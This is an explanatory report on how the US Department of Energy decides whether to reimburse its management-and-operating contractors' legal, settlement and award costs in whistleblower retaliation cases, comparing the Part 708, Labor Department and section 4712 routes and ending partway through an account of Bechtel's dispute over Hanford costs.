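# Who Pays When a Nuclear Laboratory Contractor Is Accused of Retaliation: Legal Cost Reimbursement at the US Department of Energy

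## How the Energy Department's contractor-run sites work

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories and plants that design, build and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. It also owns research laboratories in other fields and the land contaminated by nearly fifty years of weapons production. Private companies and universities operate most of these sites under contract, hiring the staff and spending DOE's money. When one of these employers punishes a worker for reporting a danger, the worker has a legal claim against the employer. DOE generally reimburses the employer's legal fees with public money.

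### Owners, operators and staff

Contractors usually run DOE sites under management and operating contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's common purchasing rules, defines these in *Management and Operating Contracts* as agreements under which a contractor operates, maintains or supports a research, production or testing establishment on the government's behalf. The government owns or controls the establishment, which must mainly serve the agency's own major programmes. DOE uses these contracts to carry out 90 percent of its mission, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026). Triad National Security, for example, runs Los Alamos National Laboratory, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs the weapons-component plant in Kansas City. Both work for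 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the semi-autonomous part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons.

In fiscal year 2023, DOE had 24 of these contracts and obligated about $36.7 billion to them, according to *Inspector General’s Budget Estimates for Audits of Certain Contractors’ Costs Need Improvement*, a July 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

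Almost everyone at such a site works for the contractor. Even the directors of the national laboratories are contractor employees, as GAO noted in a 2026 report on DOE construction projects. DOE's cleanup office, which is responsible for 15 contaminated sites, has over 25,000 contractor employees (GAO 2026). Its federal staff fell by a third in two years, to 856 at the end of fiscal year 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM*. The office therefore has roughly one federal employee for every 29 contractor employees.

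DOE has so few officials on site that it depends on contractor employees to report problems. Secretaries of Energy have repeatedly acknowledged this, according to GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016). That audit, which three senators requested, covered 87 retaliation complaints from ten sites and DOE's practice of reimbursing contractors' legal costs.

Contractors are hard to replace because the work needs rare expertise and cannot stop. For this reason, the Federal Acquisition Regulation recognizes that agencies often have little room to invite rival bids or bring in a new operator. An agency must review each contract at least every five years, but it usually changes operators because it expects better performance or lower cost. A company is therefore unlikely to lose a site over a single proven case of retaliation alone. When the operator changes, the workforce needs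 to carry over, and the rules treat an orderly transfer of staff as a characteristic of this kind of contract.

### Costs and fee

A management and operating contract is a cost-reimbursement contract. DOE repays the contractor's allowable costs, which are expenses that the contract and federal cost rules let the government cover, such as wages, equipment and electricity. The contracting officer, the government official who administers the contract, decides whether a cost is allowable. DOE usually also pays a fee, which is in effect the contractor's profit, and can withhold part of it.

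To see why the distinction matters, suppose a contractor spends $100 million in a year running a laboratory and can earn a $3 million fee. A dispute then costs it another $1 million.

| $ million | No dispute | Extra cost allowed | Extra cost disallowed | Extra cost allowed, but fee cut by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor spends | 100 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| DOE repays | 100 | 101 | 100 | 101 |
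| DOE pays as fee | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Contractor keeps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If the contracting officer allows the extra $1 million, the taxpayer pays it and the contractor pays nothing. If the officer disallows it, the contractor loses a third of its profit for the year. DOE can get the same result by reimbursing the cost and cutting the contractor's fee by $1 million. A company selling at a fixed price has to cover any extra cost from its own profit unless it can renegotiate.

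The contractor draws cash from federal accounts through a letter of credit as it spends, without submitting invoices, and DOE does not review the costs beforehand. GAO therefore treats audits after payment as the main control on improper charges. If an audit finds a cost that DOE should not have covered, the department can try to recover the money through negotiation, generally within six years.

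From 1994, DOE relied on contractors' internal auditors to examine the contractors' costs. GAO found in 2019 that more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs over ten years had not received the required audits, and in 2021 DOE's Inspector General set out to replace the system with independent audits. By December 2024, outside auditors had finished 14 audits, covering 11 contracts, and the Inspector General's new audit division had finished none. A contractor can therefore keep reimbursement for a doubtful cost for years before an independent auditor reviews it. Legal bills are a partial exception, because DOE has separate rules on how contractors manage them.

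### Who watches the sites

DOE's Office of Inspector General is an independent office inside the department whose job is to prevent and detect fraud, waste and abuse. It advises contracting officers on whether costs are allowable, though they need not follow the advice, and it investigates some of the retaliation complaints that contractor employees bring.

DOE departs most from ordinary practice in how it regulates safety. At a commercial nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets and enforces the nuclear safety rules, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, generally covers worker safety. DOE does most of this itself at its own sites. GAO called the department "unusual among nuclear facility operators" because it is its sites' main safety regulator, with authority to write the standards and penalise contractors that break them.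 DOE's Office of Enforcement investigates possible violations and can impose fines, except on the weapons agency's contractors, where that agency's administrator decides. Much of the office's information comes from violations that contractors report themselves, mostly voluntarily.

DOE is both its contractors' customer and their regulator, and it is now using its power to write rules for them. In January 2026, the industrial hygienists' association AIHA described a DOE proposal to loosen the worker-safety rule for its contractors (AIHA, 2026). The department had called some of the existing standards "overly conservative".

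The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the main outside check on nuclear safety at the weapons sites. It can investigate and make recommendations but cannot regulate. In 2010 a former manager at the waste treatment plant under construction at Hanford, in Washington State, told the board that he had lost his post in retaliation for raising safety and technical concerns. The board investigated and reported in 2011 that DOE had failed to recognise a "chilled atmosphere" at the plant and had probably contributed to it. DOE agreed to check whether other sites had the same problem.

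### What the law protects, and against what

The Whistleblower Protection Act has protected federal employees since 1989, but it does not cover people who work for contractors. DOE created its own programme for contractor employees in 1992, as the Department of Energy (2019) explained when it last overhauled the rules. Those rules are in Part 708 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, gives the wording in force in July 2026 under the title *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*.

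Under Part 708, a protected disclosure is a report of information that the employee reasonably believes reveals one of the following:

- a substantial violation of a law, rule or regulation;
- a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety;
- fraud, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds or abuse of authority.

Part 708 protects an employee only if she makes her report to a DOE official, a member of Congress, another government official who oversees the site, her employer, or a contractor higher up the contracting chain. If a technician tells her supervisor that a radiation alarm no longer works, the rule protects her as long as she reasonably believed there was a danger, even if an inspection later finds that the alarm works. It would not cover her if she told only a newspaper.

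Part 708 also protects employees who take part in a congressional proceeding or a Part 708 case, or who refuse to do dangerous or unlawful work. To be protected for refusing work, an employee must have first asked the employer to fix the problem, and the employer must have declined. The employee must also report the matter to one of the listed recipients within 30 days of refusing the work. An employee who improperly reveals classified information while making a disclosure cannot file a complaint based on those facts, which is a serious limit at a weapons laboratory.

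Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, threats or other action against a person's employment that the contractor would not have taken but for the protected conduct. Employers rarely write down their real reasons, but the burden of proof makes retaliation considerably easier to establish. The employee has to show only that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor. The contractor then has to show, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way if she had reported nothing. An engineer with a poor record can therefore still win if the contractor cannot show convincingly that the record alone would have led to his dismissal.

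### Where an employee can take a complaint

An employee who does not want to raise a concern through the chain of command can take it to an employee concerns programme run by DOE or by the contractor. To get a job or lost wages back, the employee needs to use one of the legal routes.

An employee files a Part 708 complaint with the DOE field office or headquarters official responsible for the contract, normally within 90 days of the alleged retaliation. DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates, and one of its administrative judges holds a hearing and decides the case. The judge can order reinstatement, back pay and reimbursement of the employee's reasonable legal expenses, but an employee who loses is not reimbursed.

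The Labor Department hears complaints under the Energy Reorganization Act, the federal law that protects people who report nuclear safety problems. OSHA receives the complaint, and an administrative law judge can hold a hearing. If OSHA has not ruled within a year, the employee can generally take the case to federal district court.

A section 4712 complaint is filed under 41 U.S.C. 4712, which covers employees of contractors across the federal government. The DOE Inspector General investigates without a formal hearing and sends the findings to the employee, the contractor and the Secretary of Energy, who can order a remedy that the federal courts will enforce. The program began in 2013 as a four-year pilot. Congress made it permanent in December 2016, so employees can still file complaints, although GAO still lists the pilot as expired on its page about the 2016 audit.

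Some employees can also sue directly in state or federal court, depending on the state and the facts. Union members may have a grievance procedure, and Part 708 requires employees to use any such procedure before they complain to DOE.

An employee generally cannot pursue several routes at once. DOE dismisses a Part 708 complaint if the employee also seeks a remedy for the same facts under state or other law. Exceptions include cases that the other forum rejects for lack of jurisdiction and cases that the Inspector General drops after an initial inquiry. Part 708 complaints cannot be anonymous, and DOE sends the employer a copy within 15 days of receiving one.

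A standard contract clause, which DOE reissued in plainer language in May 2026, commits contractors to the Part 708 programme and requires them to impose the same obligation on subcontractors at every tier. If a contractor refuses to comply with a final decision, the contracting officer may disallow "related costs" or terminate the contract, according to the Department of Energy's *Improper Business Practices and Personal Conflicts of Interest* (2026). Part 708 refers more vaguely to "certain costs", and neither text defines which costs these are. Both provisions apply to contractors that defy an order, so a contractor that retaliates, loses and then complies does not trigger them.

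DOE also came close to setting an expiry date for Part 708. In May 2026 it issued a rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), that would have ended Part 708 and the regulation on contractors' legal management after one year unless the Secretary extended them. DOE left out its nuclear safety rules, partly because they support the federal indemnity that covers contractors after a nuclear accident, and companies might hesitate to sign contracts without that indemnity. DOE withdrew the rule on 9 July after critical comments, but an identical proposal is still pending with no announced timetable, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 708 lapsed, the Energy Reorganization Act and section 4712 would survive because they are statutes, but the contract clause would refer to a programme that no longer existed.

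A contractor that loses one of these cases may owe back pay and the employee's legal fees on top of its own. If it wins or settles, it still has to pay its own lawyers. For the invented laboratory above, the effect on the contractor depends on whether DOE repays the extra million or it comes out of the contractor's profit. The cost rules, settlement practice, fines and fee reductions all affect how much retaliation costs the employer after the government's payments are counted.

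## When the government pays a contractor's legal bill

DOE generally reimburses a contractor's legal costs unless a rule forbids it. In a retaliation case, which rule applies depends mainly on where the employee complained. If she used DOE's Part 708 programme and the contractor lost, federal law bars DOE from paying for legal work done after the final decision, and the contracting officer decides whether DOE pays for the earlier work. If she instead made a section 4712 complaint and the Secretary of Energy ordered a remedy, the contractor must pay for its entire defence.

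### The ordinary test for a legal bill

DOE contracts that reimburse costs usually cover lawyers and litigation if the costs are reasonable and the contractor follows the cost principles and the contract's own clauses (Department of Energy, 2013). Cost principles are rules on which kinds of expenses the government can pay for. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets cost principles for all agencies, and DOE adds its own in a supplement, the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation (DEAR).

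The contractor must also keep records showing that it spent the money and that the expense belongs to the contract. If a company runs a DOE laboratory and also owns a shipyard, it cannot charge the laboratory contract for a lawsuit over the shipyard.

Lawyers' bills have to meet a further condition. Part 719 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations controls how contractors hire and pay outside lawyers. It covers every management and operating contract, as well as other contracts above $100 million under which DOE repays more than $10 million in costs. A contractor that does not comply can lose reimbursement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contractor Legal Management Requirements* (2013) sets out the main steps:

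- Within 60 days of winning the contract, the contractor gives DOE a plan explaining how it chooses outside lawyers, checks their invoices and decides when to try mediation.
- Each year it submits a legal budget, and afterwards a comparison of the budget with what it spent.
- When it expects an outside firm to do at least $25,000 of work on a matter, it sends DOE a copy of the firm's engagement letter. The letter must let DOE and GAO inspect the billing records.
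- For a "significant matter", which includes any case likely to cost more than $100,000, the outside lawyers write a staffing plan with a budget for each phase, from the first assessment to the appeal. The contractor has to notify DOE before it exceeds that budget.

The law firm must also certify each bill, acknowledging that the contractor "will be reimbursed by the Federal Government".

In August 2016, DOE applied the strictest of these controls to all retaliation cases, whatever their expected cost, so even one likely to cost only $40,000 needs a staffing plan and a phased budget. The change came in the Department of Energy's *Provisional Reimbursement and Allowability of Costs Associated with Whistleblower Actions* (2016), an acquisition letter, which is an instruction from the department's procurement chiefs to its contracting officers.

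Part 719 also requires a contractor to send DOE's lawyers a written notice before appealing a decision it lost. The notice must estimate the appeal's cost and chance of success, and state whether the contractor will pay any of the cost itself. Throughout the case, the contractor must share detailed information with DOE, on the basis that the two have a common interest in the outcome.

Following Part 719 does not guarantee payment. During the 2013 revision, one commenter objected that contractors could not rely on DOE's approvals to tell whether a cost was allowable. DOE replied that the revision did not change the contracting officer's analysis. The contracting officer can therefore refuse to pay a bill even after a DOE lawyer has accepted the defence budget.

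### DOE's rule for retaliation cases

DOE has a separate cost principle for retaliation cases, which it calls "employee whistleblower actions". The rule, DEAR 931.205-47(h), applies to contracts and subcontracts above $5 million and covers lawsuits in federal or state court, Part 708 complaints, and complaints to the Labor Department (Department of Energy, *Costs related to legal and other proceedings*).

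Besides the contractor's own legal fees, the costs include compensatory damages, back pay and the employee's legal fees, whether the contractor owes them under a judgment, an arbitration award, an agency order or a settlement. DOE can therefore reimburse a contractor for what it owes the employee. If a judge orders a laboratory to pay a dismissed engineer a year's lost salary, the contracting officer has to consider whether the taxpayer should cover it.

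The contracting officer makes the final decision on reimbursement after the case ends and must first consult a designated contact in DOE's Office of the General Counsel. The officer must consider the contract's terms, the other cost rules, the facts of the case, and federal law and policy against retaliation. The cost principle contains no presumption for or against payment and no percentage limit, and it does not specify how much weight to give a finding of retaliation.

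DOE gave its officers some help in a guide, the Department of Energy's *Costs Associated with Whistleblower Actions* (2014). It lists facts that may be pivotal, including:

- whether a judge or a jury made the finding;
- whether other employees have made similar complaints against the employer or the same individual;
- whether the contractor has taken steps to put things right.

The guide also calls for a breakdown of the bill into back pay, damages and each side's legal fees. DOE's lawyers then have 30 days to comment. The department introduced this consultation to avoid "unwarranted variation" between its sites. The test is so open that two officers could reach different answers in similar cases without either breaking the rule.

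Some contracts limit the officer's discretion. DOE's large cost-reimbursement contracts, other than management and operating contracts, include a litigation clause. It bars DOE from repaying a liability to an employee, or the related legal costs, if the contractor's managerial personnel caused the liability through wilful misconduct, lack of good faith or failure to use prudent business judgment. A finding against the company may therefore not bar repayment if a junior supervisor acted alone. The clause also bars repayment of punitive damages, unless they result from following the contract's specific terms or the contracting officer's written instructions.

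### What federal law forbids after a contractor loses

Congress has set one fixed limit on the officer's discretion. Under 42 U.S.C. 5853, DOE may not reimburse legal fees or expenses that a contractor incurs on a complaint after a decision against it on the merits. The limit applies to contracts signed on or after 8 August 2005, and to older management and operating contracts that DOE later extended without competition, so it should now cover most contracts.

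The timing depends on the forum. The Department of Energy's 2016 letter explains when the bar begins in each type of case:

| Where the employee complained | What starts the bar |
|---|---|
| DOE, under Part 708 | A final decision against the contractor by the Director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals |
| Labor Department, under the Energy Reorganization Act | A decision against the contractor by an administrative law judge |
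| Federal or state court | A final judgment against the contractor for retaliation |

In a Part 708 case, either side can appeal the administrative judge's initial decision to the Director. If a contractor loses at the hearing and appeals, the law does not stop DOE from reimbursing the cost of the appeal as well. The bar on reimbursement begins only if the Director also rules against the contractor.

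In Labor Department cases, the bar on reimbursement begins one step earlier. An administrative law judge's decision triggers it, but the investigators' initial finding before that does not. A contractor that contests the judge's decision must do so at its own expense, although it can recover the money if it succeeds.

The law also leaves out some retaliation cases. Employees can complain to the Labor Department under six environmental laws, including the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The 2016 letter applies the case-by-case test to those complaints, but the ban on reimbursement it describes for Labor Department decisions covers only cases under the Energy Reorganization Act. If a contractor loses a Clean Air Act case before an administrative law judge, the contracting officer's judgement may be the only limit on reimbursement.

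The largest gap concerns legal work before the adverse determination, when the contractor prepares its case, questions witnesses and goes through the hearing. The statute neither requires nor forbids DOE to pay for that work, and the case-by-case test applies. Under the 2016 letter, the costs of a settled case are unallowable if the officer finds that the contractor more likely than not retaliated. The same reasoning ought to apply with more force when a judge has already found retaliation. However, the letter does not explain how officers should use the test in that situation, so an officer could still approve the earlier costs of a contractor that lost.

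It is also unclear whether the bar covers the employee's award. A contractor ordinarily pays back pay after it loses, so the payment could be an "expense" incurred after an adverse determination. But the phrase "legal fees or expenses" could cover only the costs of fighting the case. Neither the 2014 guide nor the 2016 letter resolves the question.

### The stricter rule for section 4712 complaints

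A different cost principle applies when an employee makes a section 4712 complaint to the Inspector General. The government-wide rule, Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) 31.205-47, *Costs related to legal and other proceedings*, covers contractors' costs in proceedings over fraud and other violations of law. It lists retaliation complaints alongside lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

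If the agency head orders the contractor to take corrective action, such as reinstating the employee, all of the contractor's costs for that proceeding are unallowable, whether incurred before, during or after it. An investigation counts as a proceeding. The costs include bills from outside firms and the time of the company's own lawyers, managers and directors.

The bar on reimbursement depends on the Secretary's order, so an Inspector General report that supports the employee is not enough on its own. However, the rule also covers some cases that end without an order. If the Secretary takes no action on a section 4712 complaint but DOE later fines the contractor for the same retaliation, the fine makes the contractor's costs in the enforcement case unallowable. Its costs from the earlier complaint also become unallowable because both cases concern the same misconduct.

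Subcontractors are subject to the same rule. If the Secretary orders a subcontractor to reinstate a welder, the subcontractor cannot pass its legal costs up to the main contractor and on to DOE.

Even when a contractor wins, DOE can pay at most 80 percent of its reasonable costs, and only costs it has not recovered elsewhere, such as from an insurer. The Federal Register notice of the final rule confirmed that this ceiling applies to retaliation complaints as it does to the other proceedings on the list. DOE's own cost principle, by contrast, has no ceiling, so a contractor that defeats a Part 708 complaint can ask DOE to reimburse its whole legal bill.

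The choice between the two procedures can therefore change how much a contractor pays for the same conduct. The contractor could lose more money in the section 4712 case, though the employee may never know that.

### Paying while the case is still running

Retaliation cases can last for years, and the contractor's lawyers expect payment throughout. Provisional reimbursement lets DOE cover their bills before anyone knows the result. If the costs turn out to be unallowable, DOE has to recover the money.

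Under DOE's cost principle, the contracting officer can approve provisional reimbursement "in appropriate cases". The 2016 letter tightened the process. The contractor must now submit a written justification that explains the facts of the dispute and how it will control its legal costs. The officer must weigh the contractor's history of violating the laws and policies against retaliation, if any. DOE's lawyers must also take part in the decision, while the 2014 guide made consulting them optional.

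Contractors draw federal cash as they spend it, so a contractor may already have paid its lawyers with DOE's money when an official first looks at the case. The contractor can keep using that money for its defence, a settlement or an award unless the official provisionally disallows the costs. Contractors must record the costs of each retaliation case separately, including the time of in-house lawyers, so that DOE can identify them later.

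The FAR has the opposite default for section 4712 complaints, under which the contracting officer should generally withhold payment until the case ends. The officer can pay sooner if that serves the government's best interests, but the contractor must provide security or other adequate assurance and agree to repay any unallowable costs with interest. DOE's cost principle requires neither security nor interest.

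The Department of Energy's 2016 letter allows officers to accept a contractor's good record of returning overpayments as adequate assurance. The large companies and universities that run DOE's laboratories may well have such a record, so they may find the requirement for security easy to meet.

### When a decision is overturned

When a contractor loses, 42 U.S.C. 5853 bars DOE from reimbursing its later legal costs unless a higher authority reverses the decision. The contractor therefore pays for an appeal as it goes and can ask for reimbursement if it wins. For section 4712 complaints, the contractor can also ask for reimbursement after a reversal, subject to the 80 percent ceiling.

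A reversal does not entitle the contractor to reimbursement in either type of case. The 2016 letter directs contracting officers to examine both decisions and determine why the second reversed the first. Suppose an administrative judge finds that a contractor dismissed a chemist for reporting a leak, but an appeal court throws out the case because the chemist filed it too late. The court has not found that the dismissal was lawful, so the letter allows the contracting officer to give some weight to the original finding and refuse to pay. The case for reimbursement would be much stronger if the court had instead found that the contractor would have dismissed the chemist anyway for unrelated reasons.

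The officer must then judge how much weight to give a legal finding that an appeal court has set aside, which is difficult for someone whose job is handling contracts. The letter requires officers to consult DOE's lawyers, who will usually have been following the case under Part 719.

### A $600,000 defence

Suppose a contractor spends $300,000 defending itself against a Part 708 complaint before the Director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals rules for the employee. The contractor then spends another $300,000 challenging the decision in court. In a second case, the facts and costs are the same, but the employee complains under section 4712, and the Secretary orders the contractor to reinstate him after it has spent the first $300,000.

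The table shows the most that DOE can pay towards the contractor's defence. The contracting officer may allow less.

| How the case ends | Part 708 complaint | Section 4712 complaint |
|---|---|---|
| The decision against the contractor stands | $300,000 | $0 |
| An appeal reverses the decision | $600,000 | $480,000 |
| The contractor wins from the start and still spends $600,000 | $600,000 | $480,000 |

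If the contractor loses the Part 708 case, it has to pay at least the second $300,000, and the first $300,000 too if the officer disallows it. If it loses the section 4712 case, it has to pay all $600,000. For the laboratory in the previous section, with its $3 million annual fee, $300,000 is a tenth of its profit and $600,000 is a fifth.

The result also depends on when the contractor spends the money. Suppose, of the first $300,000, the contractor spent $200,000 on the Part 708 hearing and $100,000 on the appeal to the Director. Had the employee complained to the Labor Department under the Energy Reorganization Act, the bar on reimbursement would have started after the hearing. DOE could have paid at most $200,000, leaving the contractor to pay at least $400,000.

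A contractor can also avoid the bar by accepting the Director's decision. If it then spends nothing more on lawyers, it has no later costs for DOE to refuse. The contracting officer could approve the full $300,000, and the contractor would have lost the case without paying anything for its own lawyers. The statute therefore mainly discourages contractors from continuing to fight after a final loss, and does much less to make them pay for their defence before it.

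The timing of payment also differs. If the officer approves provisional reimbursement in the Part 708 case, DOE may pay the first $300,000 as the bills arrive. In the section 4712 case, the contractor would normally have to pay its lawyers itself until the case ended. A large company can easily manage that, but a small subcontractor may struggle, even if it did nothing wrong.

### Where the rules came from

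Three separate efforts produced these rules. DOE wanted to control its contractors' spending on lawyers, and later had to decide how to handle the costs of its new whistleblower programme. Congress then passed two laws limiting reimbursement, one for DOE contractors and one for contractors across the government.

DOE began formal oversight of legal spending with an interim acquisition letter in August 1994. It turned this into a policy statement in 1996 and a regulation, Part 719, in 2001. When DOE revised Part 719 in 2013, one commenter asked it to raise the threshold for a significant matter from $100,000 to $250,000. DOE refused because the lower figure had helped it find and eliminate duplicate and unnecessary legal work. Another commenter doubted that the contractors' legal plans were useful because DOE rarely referred to them, but DOE kept the plans.

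The cost principle for retaliation cases came after DOE created the Part 708 programme in 1992. DOE had to decide whether to pay contractors' costs of defending against claims that the programme had made possible. It published a final rule on reimbursement in October 2000 and issued guidance to contracting officers in May 2001. The 2014 guide replaced that guidance but kept the case-by-case test.

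Congress created the limit in 42 U.S.C. 5853 when it passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which prohibited DOE from paying for a contractor's legal work after an adverse determination. Previously, the officer could decide whether to pay for that work. Congress left other reimbursement decisions to DOE.

The government-wide rule came from the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013, which also created the section 4712 pilot. In September 2013 the agencies that write the FAR issued an interim cost rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Allowability of Legal Costs for Whistleblower Proceedings* (2013). They added retaliation complaints to an existing rule for fraud and other violations, so that rule's whole-proceeding bar and 80 percent ceiling apply to those complaints too. DOE contractors now faced two systems with different starting points, and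 DOE's officers had no single set of instructions for using both until the acquisition letter of August 2016, the year of GAO's audit.

### The rules in 2026

The federal government is rewriting its purchasing rules under an April 2025 executive order, which requires the removal of provisions that are not required by statute or needed for sound procurement. Agencies are adopting the new text through class deviations, which are agency-wide instructions to use different wording from the published regulation until a formal rulemaking updates it. DOE adopted a new version of the FAR's cost principles in August 2025. The FAR rule described above was still in the published regulation in March 2026, but DOE's officers now use the replacement text.

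In June 2026, DOE did the same with its own cost principles. The procurement heads of DOE and the National Nuclear Security Administration signed the Department of Energy's *Class Deviation Findings and Determination* (2026), which took effect when issued and lasts until they cancel it or incorporate it into the DEAR. Its plain-language edits are not meant to change any existing requirement.

The replacement text, the Department of Energy's *Part 931* (2026), keeps the cost principle for retaliation cases, including the $5 million threshold, the consultation with the General Counsel's office and the case-by-case test. Contracting officers can still approve provisional reimbursement, and contractors still cannot use DOE's cash for costs that an officer has provisionally disallowed. The definition of a retaliation case expressly includes actions that someone else files on the employee's behalf.

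The cost principle now has three paragraphs numbered (1), which will make it awkward to cite, and the text mistakenly refers to a DOE contract clause as part of the FAR. Neither drafting error appears to change who pays.

The new text also keeps compliance with Part 719 as a condition for reimbursing lawyers' bills, although Part 719 may expire. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) published a rule that would have ended Parts 708 and 719 on 13 July 2027, but it withdrew the rule in July. If DOE adopts the pending proposal instead, the two parts would probably expire later, because the executive order behind the proposal calls for expiry one year after such a rule takes effect.

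The withdrawn rule does show that DOE gave these protections lower priority than its security regulations. It would have allowed five years before the expiration of regulations on classified information, security personnel and the reliability of people who handle nuclear material, but only one year for Parts 708 and 719. DOE promised to ask for public comments before letting any regulation expire, and it could have extended each one for up to five years at a time. But according to Foley & Lardner, one commenter objected that the regulations would expire automatically even if DOE failed to ask for comments.

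If Part 719 expired, DOE would lose its right under that regulation to see budgets and staffing plans for retaliation cases. The cost principle would still require contractors to comply with a regulation that no longer existed. To impose similar terms, DOE would have to add them to each contract or write a new rule.

Losing Part 708 would also narrow the statutory bar. In cases decided by DOE itself, 42 U.S.C. 5853 applies only after the Director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals rules against a contractor under Part 708. Without Part 708 there would be no such rulings, and the statute would stop payments only after a Labor Department judge or a court had ruled against the contractor.

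## Who pays when a retaliation case is settled

The federal ban on DOE paying a contractor's lawyers (42 U.S.C. 5853) applies only after a decision against the contractor. A settlement usually ends the case before a decision, so the ban never takes effect. The contracting officer then has to judge, mostly from documents, how strong the employee's claim was.

If an employee settles a retaliation case brought under Part 708, through the Labor Department or in court, DOE can reimburse all of the contractor's costs, including the settlement payment. The contracting officer must refuse if the contractor more likely than not broke the law or policy against retaliation. If the employee filed a section 4712 complaint, DOE can reimburse at most 80 percent, and only if the claim had very little likelihood of success.

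Settlement agreements often contain a no-admission clause, under which the employer pays without admitting wrongdoing. The clause does not bind the contracting officer, who must weigh the agreement's terms along with the rest of the evidence.

### Permission to settle

Since 2013, a contractor has needed permission from DOE's lawyers to sign a settlement that requires it to pay $25,000 or more. Its request must cover the background of the case, the history of the negotiations, the proposed terms and why settling is in DOE's best interest. DOE set out these steps in a September 2016 guide to the legal management rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. A contractor's own legal management plan can set a lower threshold.

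The January 2025 text of the rule, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.719.33*, states explicitly that permission to settle does not mean that DOE will pay. If DOE's lawyers let a laboratory pay a dismissed engineer $200,000 to end his case, the contracting officer can still decide later that the laboratory must bear the $200,000 and its legal fees. Part 719 changed again in July 2026, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations, so the details may now differ.

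Subcontractors that can charge their legal costs to the main contractor must ask it for permission to settle, with the same $25,000 threshold, according to FindLaw. The main contractor may therefore have to decide whether to approve a settlement in a dispute that involves its own managers.

### Two tests for the same settlement

The Department of Energy's 2016 acquisition letter contains both tests:

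| | Part 708, Labor Department and court cases | Section 4712 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer has to decide | Whether the contractor more likely than not violated the law or policy against retaliation | Whether the claim had very little likelihood of success |
| When DOE must refuse to pay | If a violation is more likely than not | Unless the claim was very weak |
| Most that DOE can pay | 100 percent | 80 percent |

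The tests lead to the same result when the evidence of retaliation is strong, and differ most when the claim is plausible but probably wrong. If an officer thinks there is one chance in three that a laboratory dismissed a technician for reporting a faulty alarm, DOE can repay the whole cost of settling his Part 708 complaint. In a section 4712 case, DOE would probably have to refuse to repay any of it, because one chance in three is hard to describe as "very little". Neither DOE nor the courts have put a percentage on that phrase.

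The officer must put the decision in writing under both tests, and the contractor must supply the court or agency filings and the settlement agreement. In a section 4712 case, the contractor must also explain in writing why the claim was so weak. In the other cases, DOE tells its officers to ask for more information if they need it, but to avoid turning the review into "a full-dress litigation". They should also consider how the contractor has handled earlier complaints.

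For section 4712 complaints, officers must judge the strength of a claim on its facts and ignore other reasons for settling. For example, a company may settle a baseless claim because it fears that a jury will sympathise with the employee. Disregarding that fear helps a contractor that did nothing wrong.

The 2016 letter contains no instruction on which standard of proof the officer should apply. Suppose a contractor dismissed a chemist two weeks after she reported a leak, and the evidence suggests a 60 percent chance that it would have dismissed her anyway for poor work. She would probably win a Part 708 hearing, because the contractor would need clear and convincing evidence, and 60 percent falls well short. If the case settled, one officer might conclude that the contractor probably did not retaliate and approve the full cost, while another might apply the hearing's standard and refuse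 it.

### Where "very little likelihood" came from

The "very little likelihood of success" test comes from the FAR's treatment of fraud suits. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a contractor on the government's behalf. If the government stays out of the suit and the contractor settles, the contractor can recover its costs only if the suit had very little likelihood of success. A 2013 FAR amendment put section 4712 complaints under the same cost rule and applied this test to them as well.

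The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears disputes over federal contracts, had already applied the test beyond fraud suits. In 2002, in a dispute over Boeing's legal costs, it applied the test to a shareholders' lawsuit that accused company directors of failing to prevent fraud against the government. It extended the test further in *Geren v. Tecom, Inc.* (2009), also known as *Secretary of the Army v. Tecom*.

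Tecom maintained housing at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, under a cost-reimbursement contract. A former employee sued, alleging sexual harassment and dismissal in retaliation for complaining about it. Tecom spent $96,163 on lawyers and settled for $50,000, without admitting wrongdoing. It then asked the Army to reimburse the full $146,163, arguing that a trial would have cost it about $300,000.

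The court ruled against Tecom by two judges to one. The contract prohibited sex discrimination, so a loss at trial would have meant that Tecom had broken the contract, and the government does not pay for the consequences of a breach. The majority saw no reason to treat a settlement more generously, since a contractor that was certain to lose could then recover its costs "by the simple expedient of settling before the litigation is concluded". To recover its costs, Tecom therefore had to prove that the employee's claim had very little likelihood of success.

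Judge Lourie, who dissented, thought the test belonged in fraud cases, where the government is the alleged victim. He also argued that courts find it hard to estimate a claim's chances of success and that the law favours settlement. The U.S. Chamber (2009), a business lobby, asked the full court to reconsider, but the court declined that October.

Some DOE contractors argued that the ruling did not apply to them. DOE's lawyers began considering the question in 2010 and concluded in February 2012 that the ruling did apply, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit of the Department of Energy's Management of Contractor Fines, Penalties* (2016). DOE sent instructions to contracting officers in January 2014, nearly five years after the ruling, in *Allowability of Contractor Litigation Defense and Settlement Costs* (2014). DOE's lawyers acknowledged to the auditors that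 this had taken too long. Some contractors still disagreed with the lawyers' conclusion.

Bechtel, one of the objectors, took DOE to court. It was building the waste treatment plant at Hanford and had settled two lawsuits alleging discrimination and retaliation. DOE provisionally reimbursed Bechtel's $500,000 in defence costs, then disallowed them in 2016 and set out to deduct the money from future payments. Bechtel argued that its contract's litigation clause made such costs reimbursable. It also argued that DOE traditionally took on almost all the risk of this kind of work, and that contractors might refuse the work if DOE did not.

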